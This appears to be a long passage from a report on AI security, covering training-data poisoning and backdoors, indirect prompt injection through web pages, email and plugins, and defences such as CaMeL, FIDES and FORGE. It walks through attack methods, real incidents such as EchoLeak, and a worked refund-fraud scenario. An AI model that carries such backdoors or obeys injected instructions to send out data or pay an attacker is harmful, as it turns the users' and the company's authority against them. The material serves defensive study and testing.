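An attacker can also plant behaviour through the training data, without modifying the weights directly. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an outsider could get bad examples into a large public dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways to do it.

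Some image datasets are too large or too legally awkward to distribute as files. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image web addresses with captions, and users must download the images themselves. Some of the domains on the list expire over time, and anyone can then buy one and serve a different image from the same address, long after the maintainers checked the original.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the pictures in either LAION-400M (about 40,000 pictures) or COYO-700M, a similar dataset, for $60 a year. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out. It had taken nearly a year to compile, and 0.1 per cent of its pictures were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

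To see whether people still downloaded such lists, the team bought some expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. Over six months it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. It also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which it had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. In 60 per cent of trials, the model mislabelled a chosen picture as the team intended.

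The other weakness is the predictable timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. Wikipedia discourages crawling of its live pages and instead publishes regular snapshots, which many developers use as training data. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot software copies an article before then, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently. The software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of the English articles. For other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. The team made no edits, and it expects that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

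Some of this has since been fixed. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing a hash for each picture, and the team added an option to the most popular download tool that rejects pictures that don't match. The check also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites resize and recompress their images. Of 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

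For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot by a day to include editors' repairs. The delay would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch in time from about 50 to 90 per cent. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots.

Like the hashes of weights, these cannot reveal tampering that happened before the maintainers made their list.

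### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest data-poisoning experiment up to that time. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data.

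"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment on language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a made-up keyword. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then the keyword, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The two smaller models were also trained with half and twice the usual amount of clean text. Every combination was run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

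To measure gibberish, they used perplexity. If a model gives the *N* tokens of a reply the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The researchers compared replies to 300 pieces of text with and without the keyword, and counted the attack as successful if the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

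The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the company does. The team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. How well the attack worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. So adding more clean support conversations would probably not protect the assistant from a fixed number of poisoned ones.

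The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it right after initial training. Anthropic stresses that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

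### Why a random sample is unlikely to reveal the tampering

The model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016,

or 0.00016 per cent. Suppose, for simplicity, that the clean documents had the same average length. The dataset would then contain about 155 million documents, of which roughly one in 620,000 was poisoned. If a reviewer read 10,000 documents at random, her chance of seeing even one poisoned document would be

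1 − (1 − 1/620,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 per cent.

By the rule of three, she would have to read about 1.9 million documents for a 95 per cent chance. At one a minute, that would take about 31,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work.

A program could search every document instead of a sample and easily find long runs of random tokens. But someone first has to think of looking for gibberish, and an attacker with a different aim would write something more readable.

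Testers would probably not notice a drop in the model's general quality either. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a known share *ε* of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was about *Cε*ᵃ, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. This kind of damage depends on the corrupted share, which was minute in the 250-document study. Halder and colleagues used much larger shares and did not measure backdoors, so their formula cannot predict the result for 250 documents. It does suggest why a dataset can carry a backdoor even when its average effect on the model looks normal.

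### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users who introduced themselves as Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

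They explain this with a simple regression model. Roughly, the tendency to use German is *a* when the task is to write number lists, plus *b* when the user is Michael. The poisoned examples always combine the two, so they establish only that *a* + *b* = 1, and training tends to attribute the tendency to the task. The model therefore answers in English when Michael asks for a story. The clean examples have the same task but no tendency towards German, so *a* must be 0 and *b* must be 1, and the name alone now triggers German.

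The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated data did not produce it. It also appeared with more worrying behaviour. One set of training examples, in which a model cheated on small tasks under a special instruction, had almost no wider effect by itself, but mixing in clean examples raised the share of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

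An inspector might test a suspicious batch of data by training a small trial model on it. These results show that the trial model can behave well even when the batch is dangerous in combination with other data. If a company buys a few hundred conversations from a contractor and adds them to its own, it should test a model trained on the whole mixture.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would be more useful to most attackers than one that makes a chatbot produce gibberish. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The models learned from the poisoned text to download and run an attacker's script when they saw a trigger.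 In some experiments the trigger was a rare string, and in others it was any file path that contained a certain company's name. Such paths would occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not need to place a trigger there.

When 0.1 per cent of the web text was poisoned, the largest agent issued the command for 92.7 per cent of the prompts that contained such a path, and the smallest for 13.1 per cent. On ordinary prompts the agents almost never issued it, and they did as well on general tests as agents without the backdoor. The clean training had little effect on the largest agent's rate, which was already 92.0 per cent after the first stage.

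A prompt counted as a success in these percentages if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent that issued it 8 per cent of the time on every prompt would score about 93 per cent. An attacker may well get many attempts, but these percentages do not measure the risk in a single session.

At 0.1 per cent, the poison also amounted to about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When the team cut this to 2,500 in one training run with the rare string as the trigger, the success rate fell from 20 to 1.4 per cent. So this behaviour needed many more documents than the gibberish did, at least to work often. The success rate rose with model size, and nobody has tested how far this continues.

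The most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software update that mentioned the rule in passing. Imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger worked much less well, reaching only 3.2 per cent in the largest agent. This makes it harder to filter training data, because a filter can detect the layout of a fake conversation more easily than a false statement in a plausible note.

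### Getting poisoned text into a web crawl

An attacker who does not own popular websites could post comments on other people's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would end up in a training dataset. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of a sample of crawled pages. In a simulation that put text into saved copies of those pages, 71.9 per cent of the comments survived when a program extracted the text, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the usual filters for quality and language. The overall chance is

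0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 per cent. To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. That is a lot of spam, but automated accounts could do it. The estimate leaves out moderators and spam filters that might delete the comments before a crawler arrives.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but preserved about two-thirds of misleading claims.

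They also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival. The bias was clear after the initial training, but clean fine-tuning reduced it, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. By contrast, the attack that made agents run an attacker's script was more successful in larger models. One possible reason is that a general preference affects many ordinary answers, which fine-tuning can correct, whereas a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears.

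### Evidence from real attacks

Confirmed cases of this kind of harm are rare. In his talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) counted about 6,000 papers on attacking machine learning and almost no real attacks. He and his colleagues also searched two image datasets for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed, and found one, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

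The malicious uploads of 2026 all relied on a hostile program or template that came with the weights, not on behaviour that a model had learned in training. This is consistent with attackers choosing the easiest method that works. A script that steals passwords works as soon as somebody runs it, while a poisoned web page may never enter a dataset, and the attacker may wait months for a model that trains on it. Anthropic considers access to the data a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

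However, a low count is weaker evidence about planted behaviour than about malicious files. Researchers can find a hidden program by scanning a file, but a backdoor with a rare trigger may do nothing for years, and when it does act, the victim may mistake the result for an ordinary model error. The search for purchased domains would also have missed an attacker who owned a website from the start. The lack of cases is a fair reason to doubt that poisoning has already caused widespread harm, but it is weak evidence about how many models contain backdoors that nobody has triggered yet.

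The company can reasonably start with the attacks that people have seen in practice. Choosing safetensors, reading the code and templates in the folder, and checking the publisher's signature take about an afternoon. The company can never finish looking for planted behaviour, but Hu and colleagues point out that a backdoored agent does damage only when it issues a command, whatever the trigger, and that ordinary software can check the command before it runs.

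## Plugins, retrieved text and other outside input at run time

Even if the company verified its model's weights and read every training example, its assistant might still obey strangers, because at run time it reads text that strangers wrote. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when that text is inside a web page, email or file that the model has to read for its job. How much harm it can do depends largely on the plugins the model can call.

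### How an assistant becomes a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone misleads into using its authority for them. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a computer's billing file. A user who lacks that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name. The compiler overwrites the bills because the system checks only the compiler's permission, not the user's.

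Suppose the company gives its staff a version of the assistant that can read web pages and edit calendars. An employee asks for a summary of a public page about choosing passwords. Somebody has edited the page to ask AI assistants to put "buy a cactus" in the reader's calendar for Friday. A check at each step fails to stop this request, so the employee gets both the summary and the reminder.

1. The search tool finds the page. It ranks pages by relevance and doesn't check who wrote them.
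2. A filter scans the page for malicious code and for phrases from earlier attacks. A polite request about a cactus matches neither.
3. The software pastes the page into the prompt, below the employee's request. It may put markers around the page to show that the text came from outside, but the markers are just more text, and the model may ignore them.
4. The model's next output is a call to the calendar plugin. Its training to put the user's instructions first should have prevented this, but such training doesn't work every time.
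5. The surrounding software checks that the call is correctly written and that the assistant may use the calendar. It doesn't check whether the employee asked for a calendar entry.
6. The calendar service checks the access token, which really is the employee's, and adds the entry. The log attributes it to the employee.

A tester who examined the calendar service alone would find nothing wrong with it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't have to steal the agent's credentials or break into the tool. The same six steps could send out a list of customers if the agent used an email plugin instead of the calendar.

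The company could make the assistant ask the employee before every action. But Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that frequent confirmation requests tire people out, and that an attacker can also trick the person confirming.

### Why instructions and data share one channel

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two problems is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar remedy for language models. He explains that a database handles instructions and data differently, while a language model only ever predicts the next token.

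In simplified notation, a database runs

execute(command, visitor's text),

with a separate place for each input. A language model computes

P(next token | *i*₁ … *i*ₖ *u*₁ … *u*ₘ *d*₁ … *d*ₙ),

where the *i* tokens are the company's instructions, the *u* tokens are the employee's request and the *d* tokens are the web page. The letters are only for the reader's benefit. The model receives one continuous list, and any token in it can affect the prediction.

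Developers can train a model to give some text priority, mark outside text more clearly, or try to detect attacks. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way database injection is, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises companies to limit what a successful attack can do, and not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

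He argues from how models work and presents his conclusion as likely. Engineers could attach a source label to every token, but the model would still have to learn from examples to ignore commands in text labelled as untrusted, and what it learned might fail on an unusual command. The adaptive attacks that beat most published defences more than 90 per cent of the time support his view.

He also recommends a simple rule from an online exchange between two programmers: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't edit the employee's calendar, so the assistant couldn't edit it after reading a stranger's page. This rule would have stopped the cactus reminder, but it would also stop the assistant from adding a concert to the calendar when the employee had asked it to look up the date on a public website.

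### What a plugin adds

Many plugins connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 so that developers would not have to write a new connection for every combination of model and tool. A program called an MCP server provides the tools and sends the agent's software a list of each tool's name, plain-language description and accepted inputs. The software normally puts this list in the prompt so that the model can call them.

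A tool's description affects the model's behaviour even if the model never calls the tool. A weather plugin's description might include an instruction to consult the plugin before answering any question, including questions about passwords. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that such instructions are hard to forbid because a description is supposed to influence the model.

The description can also change after the company approves it. If the plugin runs on somebody else's server, that server can send a new description at any time. The company can store a hash of the description and require fresh approval whenever it changes, but this check can't detect changes to the program itself. A weather plugin could start recording every question it receives while its description stays the same.

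A plugin is also an ordinary program. It uses packages other people wrote and often holds a credential for an outside service. If the company connects a mail plugin so that the assistant can search old messages, and the credential also allows sending, the assistant can send email too. A flaw in one of the plugin's packages could expose the credential without involving the model.

Plugins can also create a security risk in combination, even if none of them contains a flaw. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads text from potential attackers and can send data out. A mail plugin can provide all three capabilities by itself, but they can also come from separate plugins. If three of an agent's plugins read outside text, four read private data and two can send messages, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 ways to choose one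 of each, and any of these combinations could let an attacker steal data.

Marketplaces let people install add-ons from strangers in a few clicks. ClawHub, the marketplace mentioned earlier for its malicious entries, offers add-ons for a personal agent called OpenClaw, and these can contain written instructions as well as code. A malware scanner may detect a script that steals passwords, but it has no comparable way to assess English text that tells an agent to copy its notes to a web address, an instruction that some legitimate add-ons also contain.

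### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the security group Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix in May. An attacker only had to send the victim an email, and the victim did not have to click anything. When Copilot later read the email, the text could make it find private data and put it into a web request that the attacker could see.

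Two boundaries failed in EchoLeak: an outsider's email acted as an instruction, and private data then left the organisation. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation". Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that Microsoft knew of no customers attacked this way.

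An ordinary web test might have covered the outgoing request but would have treated the text of an email as harmless data. EchoLeak was only partly a blind spot, though. Microsoft had built a classifier to catch this type of attack and a filter to remove suspicious links, and Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* explains how the researchers got past both. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier warning, a Copilot flaw found in February 2024 and fixed that July. A malicious email led Copilot to collect private data and hide it in a link, though the victim still had to click. The testers knew the threat but evidently had not tried a route past all the defences.

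ShadowLeak, a flaw that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it had found. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's browser and network monitoring might not have recorded it. A company that tested only its own computers would have missed this, no matter what inputs it gave the agent. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no evidence of real victims.

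Flaws in a supplier's software can expose a company's systems even without prompt injection. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how Cathedral's staff tried for several days to get in, then used agents that got in through flaws in third-party business software in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that they had accessed some sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details for certain customers, but no source code or model weights.

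The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security consequences and of hiding some of its activity, in breach of the rules of Anthropic's programme for outside testers. Cathedral responded that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with industry practice. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, adds that Anthropic switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and that there was no sign anyone else had exploited them.

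An ordinary penetration test could have found these flaws if its scope had included the suppliers' software. The flaws were unrelated to model opacity. They support the premise that outsiders supply parts of a system, but they also show that this is true of any company that buys software. AI mattered here mainly because it made the search faster.

### Enforcing fixed rules outside the model

The main defence against prompt injection is to treat the model as untrusted and have ordinary software decide which actions may go ahead, rather than rely on the model to resist the attack. An early version was Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023, which uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, developed the idea into a working system.

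Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the password page to be sent to her colleague Priya. CaMeL handles the request in four steps.

1. A privileged model reads the employee's request, but not the page, and writes a short program: fetch the page, summarise it, send the summary to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the page.
3. A quarantined model, which can't call any tools, reads the page and returns a summary.
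4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the call with a security policy and allows or refuses it.

The sentence about the cactus can reach only the quarantined model. It can't add a calendar entry, because the privileged model wrote the program before the page was fetched and included no calendar call. But the quarantined model might still write a bad summary or insert a customer's address into it, so CaMeL also tracks data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. If the summary included a confidential note that Priya isn't allowed to see, the policy could stop the message.

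FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records its permitted readers. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

may read a text that combines the two. For an action with consequences, such as a payment, FIDES can require that only trusted data influenced the decision to take it.

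This rule alone would lead to the label explosion described earlier, so FIDES keeps untrusted text, such as an email, out of the prompt. It stores the text under a name such as "email 1", and the planning model can have a tool forward "email 1" without reading it. When the plan depends on the email's content, a separate model can answer a narrow question, such as whether the sender wants a meeting. A yes-or-no answer leaves very little room for an attacker's instructions, so the company might choose to let it influence the plan. Twenty such answers can still distinguish about a million (2²⁰) cases, so the risk also depends on the number of questions.

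Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, take a third approach and leave the agent as it is. Their monitor, called FORGE, records which documents and messages could have influenced each action, and checks the action against written rules just before it happens. One rule, in ordinary logical notation, is

Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*).

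FORGE blocks any message to an outsider that depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. For example, if an agent read a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction, opened an internal file and then tried to email someone outside the company, FORGE would block the email without having to determine what prompted it.

### Measured security and lost usefulness

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, the set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks described earlier. When Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions and FIDES carried out none. But FIDES also completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

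Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. A few attacks succeeded with its policy checks off and none with them on, but turning them on cut the share of tasks that CaMeL completed by about half. The table compares these results with two sets of rules that Palumbo and colleagues enforced through FORGE. The tests used different models and tasks, so the rows are not a ranking.

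| Test | Successful attacks, without and with rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, FIDES (average of four settings) | 152 and 0 | 84% and 50% |
| Garby and colleagues, CaMeL (banking only) | A few and 0 | About 75% and 37.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, rules taken from FIDES | 14.1% and 0.6% | 83.7% and 33.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, rules about each action's origin | 14.1% and 0.9% | 83.7% and 62.5% |

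The zero for FIDES needs careful interpretation because its developers labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company has to choose its labels before it sees the attacks, and may wrongly trust a field such as a file name. If the labels are right, though, these results should hold up better against adaptive attacks than a detector's would, because rewording a message doesn't weaken a fixed rule.

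Usefulness falls partly because some tasks require exactly what the rules forbid, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file. In other cases, the model struggles with an unfamiliar way of working. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes CaMeL runs that found the right documents and then stopped without giving an answer. Better models have less trouble with this. FIDES completed 41 per cent of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68 per cent with o1, a reasoning model.

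Under the rules taken from FIDES, an agent that has read untrusted text can't take any consequential action. Palumbo and colleagues' own rules allow an action if the user asked for it and its details, such as the recipient, came from an acceptable source. Agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under these rules, with about the same security.

Rules can even improve an agent's work. In a test with simulated airline customers, FORGE enforced the airline's written policies, and the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. When FORGE blocked an action, it gave the reason, and the agent could try something else. The test measured ordinary mistakes rather than attacks, but it suggests that rules hinder an agent little when a company can say clearly what the agent should do.

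### What the rules leave open

CaMeL and FIDES both trust the descriptions of their tools. This is reasonable if the company wrote the tools itself, but it doesn't account for malicious plugins. A plugin's misleading description would reach the planning model as trusted text, so the company would have to vet it by other means.

The rules also can't separate good instructions from bad ones when the user has asked the agent to follow them. Garby and colleagues built an agent with constant checks, and it failed in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking the data can't prevent this, because the user had authorised the agent to act on the file. An agent could refuse all such requests or ask a person to check the payment.

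The tracking itself can contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss information revealed by a step the program skips. For example, a program might start with a public note saying "rich" and change it to "not rich" if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the note stays the same, so CaMeL doesn't mark it as secret, although anyone who reads it learns something about the balance. An attacker would probably find this hard to exploit, because he can't write the program. Garby and colleagues wrote a computer-checked proof that the software running their own agent protects labelled data correctly, which avoids such errors.

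Connecting several protected agents can also undo the protection. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL. One looked up job applicants in a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The first two agents safely handled an attacker's instruction in the database as untrusted data. But the coordinator included it in its request to the third agent, which treated every request from the coordinator as a trusted instruction. The third agent sent a summary to the right colleague and also emailed it to the attacker.

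In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never when the agents also passed trusted instructions and untrusted data to each other separately. The difference between 0.2 per cent and zero matters more than its size suggests, because the 0.2 per cent comes from a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers had already shown that someone who knew about the gap could exploit it.

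Agents that look at a screen and click are harder to protect, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a privileged model write a plan with branches for everything it expected to see, such as "if there is a cookie notice, close it". The protected agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add a step to the plan but could make an advertisement look like a cookie notice, so that the agent clicked on it and ended up on the attacker's website.

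FORGE can block only the actions that pass through its checks. It can't stop a program that opens its own network connection without using the monitored software, and in the AgentDojo tests it did not check the agent's final written answer, where the remaining attacks succeeded.

### Whether opacity still matters

If these designs work, a company may not need to understand its model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so it protects a system even when nobody can inspect the model's internals. FORGE also makes no assumptions about the model's reasoning, so its guarantee would be the same even if the model had misunderstood the task, obeyed an attacker or contained a backdoor.

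This is a strong answer for harms that a rule about actions can describe. The company can test the rules like any other software, and a reviewer can read them. This answer also weakens the argument that opacity leaves blind spots everywhere, because a failure inside the model doesn't matter to security if the rules block every harmful action it could cause.

Without its policies, CaMeL gives less protection than this. Separating the two models keeps attackers' text away from the planner, but the planner still decides what the program does. A planner with a backdoor in its weights could write a harmful program in response to an innocent request. Only the policy checks could then stop the program, and somebody has to write those policies. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy correctly expresses what the user wants. This brings back the problem of incomplete specification, though for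 a short list of actions instead of every possible reply.

Opacity still matters wherever people rely on what the model says. When a customer asks whether an email is really from the company, the assistant can wrongly say yes without calling a tool or breaking a rule. The company has to test the model itself to find out how often this happens.

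## Mapping the trust boundary for a security test

Rules outside the model can block a harmful action only if someone has realised that an outsider could cause it. Testers can look for such actions by mapping the system. They list its parts, find out who can change each one, and mark where an outsider's text or data can affect an action the system is allowed to take.

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen appliances has a customer-service agent. The agent answers questions about orders and can refund up to €50 without approval. The shop downloaded a public model, and a contractor fine-tuned it on the shop's old conversations and a public dataset of customer-service chats. When a customer writes, software searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. The store holds the returns policy, manufacturers' manuals, notes from the warehouse and the returns forms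 that customers fill in. The agent pays refunds through a plugin from a payment company.

### Five steps

1. List the components. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* recommends drawing how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, listing the parts at each point, and naming an owner or supplier for each part. A diagram with a single box for "the AI" hides most of what an attacker could change. The list should also include parts that customers never see. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, counts message filters and the code that evaluates a model, because someone who controlled a filter could switch it off for chosen users.
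2. Record who can change each component, and when. A customer who fills in a returns form can't read or edit the other documents in the store, but can add one. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this the ability to "contribute". They consider it especially damaging for AI because it is enough for prompt injection and some kinds of data poisoning.
3. Mark where untrusted content meets authority. In the prompt, customers' text meets the shop's instructions. At the refund plugin, the agent's output meets the shop's money. Microsoft advises teams to treat every boundary where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default.
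4. Choose a test for each crossing, and decide beforehand what will count as a failure. For the plugin, the shop might use the rule that no refund goes out until the warehouse has the item.
5. Write down what remains unknown. The shop may have no idea who can reach the contractor's storage, for example. Once that is in the report, the shop can ask the contractor about it.

The document store needs several tests, because a returns form goes through five stages before it affects a reply. OWASP AI Exchange lists these as collecting the documents, indexing them for search, retrieving passages that match a question, adding the passages to the prompt, and generating the reply. It places a trust boundary at each stage. The index holds copies, so a form the shop has deleted may still turn up in answers. The index may also not apply the access rules on the original files, which could let one customer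 see another's form.

A tester can check for the first problem by deleting a document and then asking about it. For the second, she can log in as one customer and ask for details that appear only on another's form. She should also make the permission check fail, because some systems then answer without it.

The table shows a first version of the shop's map.

| Component | Who can alter it | When it changes | Available check | Remaining blind spot |
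|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | Its publisher, and anyone who can write to the shop's copy | When the shop adopts a new version | Compare the hash and signature, scan for backdoors, test its behaviour | Triggers and failures that nobody tried |
| Public dataset | Its maintainers, and people who post on the sites it draws from | At each release | Compare the hash, search for odd or repeated text | Planted text that reads normally and was there before the maintainers made the hash |
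| Contractor's fine-tuning | The contractor's staff, and anyone who gets into its storage | Each time the contractor retrains | Ask for a full list of the data, compare the result with the public model | Whether the delivered weights really came from the listed data |
| Instructions and settings | The shop's staff | Any working day | Keep old versions, have a second person review changes | Effects of new wording on cases outside the tests |
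| Document store | Staff, manufacturers, and customers who submit forms | Many times a day | Limit who can add what, test with planted instructions | Documents that arrive after the test |
| Search index | The indexing software, and anyone with write access to the index | Whenever a document enters or leaves the store | Compare index entries with the original documents | Passages that surface only for unusual questions |
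| Refund plugin | The payment company, and the shop's administrators | Whenever the payment company updates it | Send requests that it should refuse, restrict its credential | Changes on the payment company's own servers |

The "who can alter it" column takes the most work, because the answer is often someone outside the company. If the shop rented its model instead of downloading it, it could not check a hash or scan the weights either. OWASP AI Exchange advises customers in that position to require the missing check from the supplier and to verify the supplier's evidence.

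### An attack through several components

Before it pays, the shop's refund plugin needs an order number, an amount, and a yes-or-no answer to whether the item has come back. The agent supplies all three, and works out the yes-or-no answer from the returns forms and the warehouse's notes. An attacker might exploit this in five steps.

1. He posts invented customer-service conversations on a forum that the dataset's maintainers collect from. Whenever a customer in these conversations mentions a certain parcel depot, which does not exist, the agent treats the item as returned.
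2. The maintainers include the conversations in their next release, and the contractor trains the model on it.
3. The attacker orders a €45 kettle, keeps it, and names the depot in the comment box of a returns form.
4. He asks for a refund. The agent retrieves the form and tells the plugin that the kettle has come back.
5. The plugin finds a genuine order and an amount below €50, and pays.

Every component would pass its own test. The dataset matches its published hash because the planted conversations were in the official release. The model handles ordinary requests correctly because none of them names the depot. A scanner that searches the document store for hidden instructions finds only a place name. The payment company has tested both answers, and the plugin pays on "yes" and refuses on "no", as documented. Even a test of the whole system would miss the problem unless the tester happened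 to use the depot's name.

But the map contains enough information to find this path. Outsiders can add to both the training data and the documents, and the payment depends on an answer that the model writes. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a rule. Let *F* be the set of things an attacker could do to the system's parts, and let *R* be the set of things a particular attack requires. The attack is in scope if

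for every *r* in *R*, some *c* in *F* satisfies *r*.

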